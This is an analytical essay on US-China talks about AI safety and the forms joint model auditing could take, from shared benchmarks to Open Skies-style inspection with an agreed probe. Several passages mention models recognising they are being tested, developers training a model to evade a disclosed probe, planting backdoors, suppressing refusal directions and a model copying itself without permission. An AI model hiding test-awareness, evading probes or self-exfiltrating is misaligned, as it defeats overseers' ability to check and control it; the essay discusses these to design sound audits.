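The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua had met unofficially since 2019 and helped prepare for the talks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former American official recalls that China was unhappy about export controls and at first unreceptive to the proposal. It agreed after realising that the world expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside.

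The Geneva meeting achieved little, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes to a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. Such a mismatch would especially hamper talks about auditing, because delegates who have never run a test would struggle to compare testing methods.

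In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for well over a year. The Trump administration initially dismissed AI safety, but ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes a change after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. An executive order later set up voluntary government oversight of models for the 30 days before their release.

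Trump and Xi agreed to start an official AI dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced this as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to focus on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

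When Xi visited Washington in September, the US and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese one to AI. The White House did not define an incident, as Stan notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

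In a speech on 10 November, Bessent brought the talks closer to auditing by saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, but his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) do not mention progress on testing methods. The presidents are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

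### Four forms of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers when rivals cooperate on AI safety research. The work may advance AI capabilities in general or help a rival catch up. It may also reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure, or give a rival's staff the chance to plant a backdoor or misuse shared resources. The team judged that research on verifying claims about AI, and on agreed protocols, was less risky than shared infrastructure or evaluations. It did not assess interpretability separately, but the same dangers can be used to compare the four main possible forms of joint auditing.

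| Form of cooperation | Access needed | What each side must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods and benchmarks | None to the other side's models | That the shared tools work and contain no backdoor |
| Each country audits its own models and publishes the evidence | Full access at home, none abroad | That the foreign auditor is honest and competent |
| Each examines the other's open-weight models | Public weights | Very little, if others can repeat the work |
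| Joint inspection of closed models | Supervised access to private weights | That visitors will not steal and hosts will not deceive |

Sharing methods is the easiest way to start, and researchers already exchange many of them. Bucknall and colleagues cite research software such as NNsight, a package for studying the internals of open-weight models. The United States set a precedent for giving a safety tool to an enemy in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

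Methods for testing models can also be used to improve them. Telling a model to "think step by step" helps it perform at its best, which is useful to both evaluators and developers. A benchmark for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress. Interpretability methods have the same problem. Alibaba's team used sparse autoencoders to train better models, and anyone who finds a model's refusal direction can suppress it. Since those methods are already public, an official exchange would add little risk.

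Benchmarks lose their value if developers train on the questions. Two countries could avoid this by sharing a test's design while each keeps its own questions secret. A good score can also be misleading if the model recognised that it was being tested. If interpretability gave both countries a reliable way to detect this, they could compare their results with more confidence, without having to reveal anything about a particular model.

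When a country audits its own models, its auditors can in principle inspect the training data, which helped most in the experiments with hidden objectives. Foreign readers see only what the auditors publish. If parts of that are redacted, as Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, a Chinese reader would have even less reason than an American one to accept the conclusions.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verifiable audits, whose reported results outsiders can check. They distinguish verification from assessment. An auditor who tries to discover what data a model was trained on is assessing it and may learn a lot, while one who only checks the claim that it was trained on a particular dataset is verifying and should learn much less.

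Cryptography offers one way to do this. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its model, a short code that would change if any weight changed. Suppose its auditor then reports that the model gave harmful answers to 12 of 1,000 agreed prompts. With a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, the auditor could prove to foreigners that the model with that fingerprint produced those answers. They would still need to know that the prompts were hard enough and that customers receive the same model.

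Such a proof could also confirm that a probe gave a certain reading on the model's activations, but not that the reading means "deception", because that is an interpretation rather than a calculation. Interpretability would therefore help a domestic auditor find problems but add less to the evidence that foreigners can check.

### Looking inside each other's models

China and the United States can each examine the other's open-weight models without an agreement, and American institutions already do. The weights are public, so the developer has no secrets left in them to protect. But a report about a flaw may help criminals exploit it, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The two governments could at least agree to warn a developer before publishing details of a serious flaw, as security researchers often do.

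Open weights also suit interpretability best because they give auditors white-box access. But this arrangement is lopsided, because American companies keep their strongest models private while several leading Chinese companies have published theirs. Americans could inspect important Chinese products, but the Chinese could inspect only models like Llama and GPT-OSS, not Claude or GPT-6. Chinese companies might also conclude that openness mainly brings foreign criticism, which would give them another reason to stop publishing weights.

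Joint inspection of closed models would remove that imbalance, but it involves all four dangers. The British and American institutes could test o1 together because their governments are close allies. The US government accuses Chinese companies of copying American models using only their answers, so it seems very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors record activations as well.

Interpretability makes cooperation on audits harder, because the access that helps an auditor most also reveals the most about the model. To train a sparse autoencoder for a private model, outside auditors would need a vast number of its activations, and the result would show them in detail what the model had learned. If the owner trained the autoencoder instead, the auditors would have to trust the owner's work.

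Bucknall and colleagues mention the Open Skies Treaty as a possible model for a compromise. It allows member countries to fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory, using certified sensors with a fixed resolution. The observed country may inspect the plane first or supply its own.

An equivalent for AI might be a single agreed probe that detects whether a model internally represents a prompt as a test. The model's owner would run it on its own computers while the visitors watched, and the visitors would take away only a yes or no for each prompt. This would greatly reduce how much information could leak, since even a small model like Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers, or about 131,000 per token in total.

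Disclosing the probe in advance would also limit what the visitors could find, because the developer might train a model to avoid triggering it, just as a country can hide a tank from a camera if it knows what the camera can see. Visitors could make this harder by choosing the prompts on the day of the visit. They would also need the model's fingerprint to check that the owner had not shown them a safer model. Politics could still end the arrangement. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

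### Arguments about good faith

Advocates of technical exchange do not necessarily expect the two governments to trust each other. According to Concordia AI's summary of her views, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic". She prefers cooperation on narrow subjects where both countries face the same risk, including through technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. One of her reasons is that a country might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

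The Hugging Face incident made that danger easier to imagine. If AI agents from a Beijing laboratory broke into an American hospital's systems, US officials would have to decide quickly whether someone had ordered the break-in. The laboratory's records could help, but only if the officials had a way to check them.

Some doubt that Beijing wants this kind of exchange. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that the United States should combine a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. The Geneva talks give this view some support, since the Chinese delegation apparently cared more about chips than about extreme risks. China might also use safety talks to bargain for chips. The Carnegie Endowment discusses a possible "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease its export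 controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

McGuire's argument is strongest against promises that nobody can check. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a good test, Americans can use it whatever the laboratory's motives. An audit of public weights doesn't depend on good faith either. China's good faith matters much more if Americans have to rely on a Chinese audit of a closed model. McGuire also accepts a narrow dialogue, so he and Xiao may disagree more about whether to apply pressure during talks than about whether to hold them.

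Many Chinese commentators object to this pressure. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by the former American diplomat Kimmel, cites an article in Chinese state media that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on methods for evaluating models, but only if they are reciprocal. She says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone. She also warns against using AI security as a general excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

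Some evidence supports these commentators. The centre that tested DeepSeek is part of the US Commerce Department, which also tightened chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit. Bessent spoke about exchanging testing methods, and ten days later described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably fear that any fault found in a joint audit would be used to justify another restriction.

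But a biased motive doesn't make a measurement wrong, and Chinese researchers could publish a rebuttal if the DeepSeek numbers were mistaken. The suspicion is more reasonable about which models the Americans test and how they use the results.

Washington may not want much cooperation either. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed the technology. They would probably accept an exchange of methods, but almost certainly not a treaty that obliged an American company to admit foreign inspectors.

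Each side's precautions also seem to confirm the other's fears. If Washington follows McGuire's advice, Chinese commentators will see more evidence of containment. If Beijing then demands fewer restrictions in return for cooperating, American sceptics will conclude that it only wanted chips. Kimmel notes that unrelated disputes have derailed earlier talks. In 2026 Bessent has handled AI together with trade, so an argument about tariffs could easily interrupt an exchange about testing.

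### Would a shared method produce shared trust?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that countries would be more likely to trust verification tools they had developed together. This is plausible, particularly if the countries build the tools in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws in them. But auditors who trust the same tool can still disagree about what counts as a fault in a model.

An American and a Chinese auditor could agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it is faulty. Suppose both use Jiralerspong and Bricken's software to compare Qwen with Llama. Both find Qwen's Communist Party feature and see how suppressing it changes Qwen's answer about Tiananmen Square. The American reports the feature as a fault. The Chinese auditor, who works under laws that require restrictions on content, reports that the model is working properly and would be faulty without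 the feature.

China and Western countries should find it easier to agree on audits that test whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, since neither side wants a model to help an amateur make nerve gas. They would still need a common limit on how often a model may give useful help. A model that does so in 3% of attempts would fail under a limit of 1% but pass under a limit of 5%.

Auditors using interpretability could also disagree at an earlier stage, because someone has to decide what a feature represents. In behavioural tests, they can usually count how often a model complies with harmful requests. Some of Qwen's political features did not appear in every training run, so two honest teams with the same software could list different features. Mutual recognition would therefore probably work better for behavioural tests, at least at first. Countries could accept each other's measurements,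 as Zhou proposed, and still decide for themselves whether a model was acceptable.

AI auditors have plenty of methods but no agreed limit to check models against. The United States and the Soviet Union had the opposite problem with nuclear testing. They agreed in a 1974 treaty to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but disagreed about how to measure compliance. In 1988 their scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. A shared method could help settle the dispute because both sides knew what would count as a violation.

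The two governments may have to start on this because of the incident channel, since officials need to decide which events are serious enough to report before they can use it sensibly. Bucknall and colleagues recommend work on a common definition of an AI incident. A short, agreed list of faults, such as a model copying itself to outside computers without permission, would give joint auditors something to test for.

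Researchers could also avoid the argument about values by planting the faults themselves. A Chinese team could hide a harmless but unusual behaviour in a version of Llama, an American team could do the same with Qwen, and each could search the other's model. Both teams would learn whether the searches had succeeded, and so how far to trust each other's auditors. They would need only public weights and a modest number of chips, and universities could begin before the next summit.
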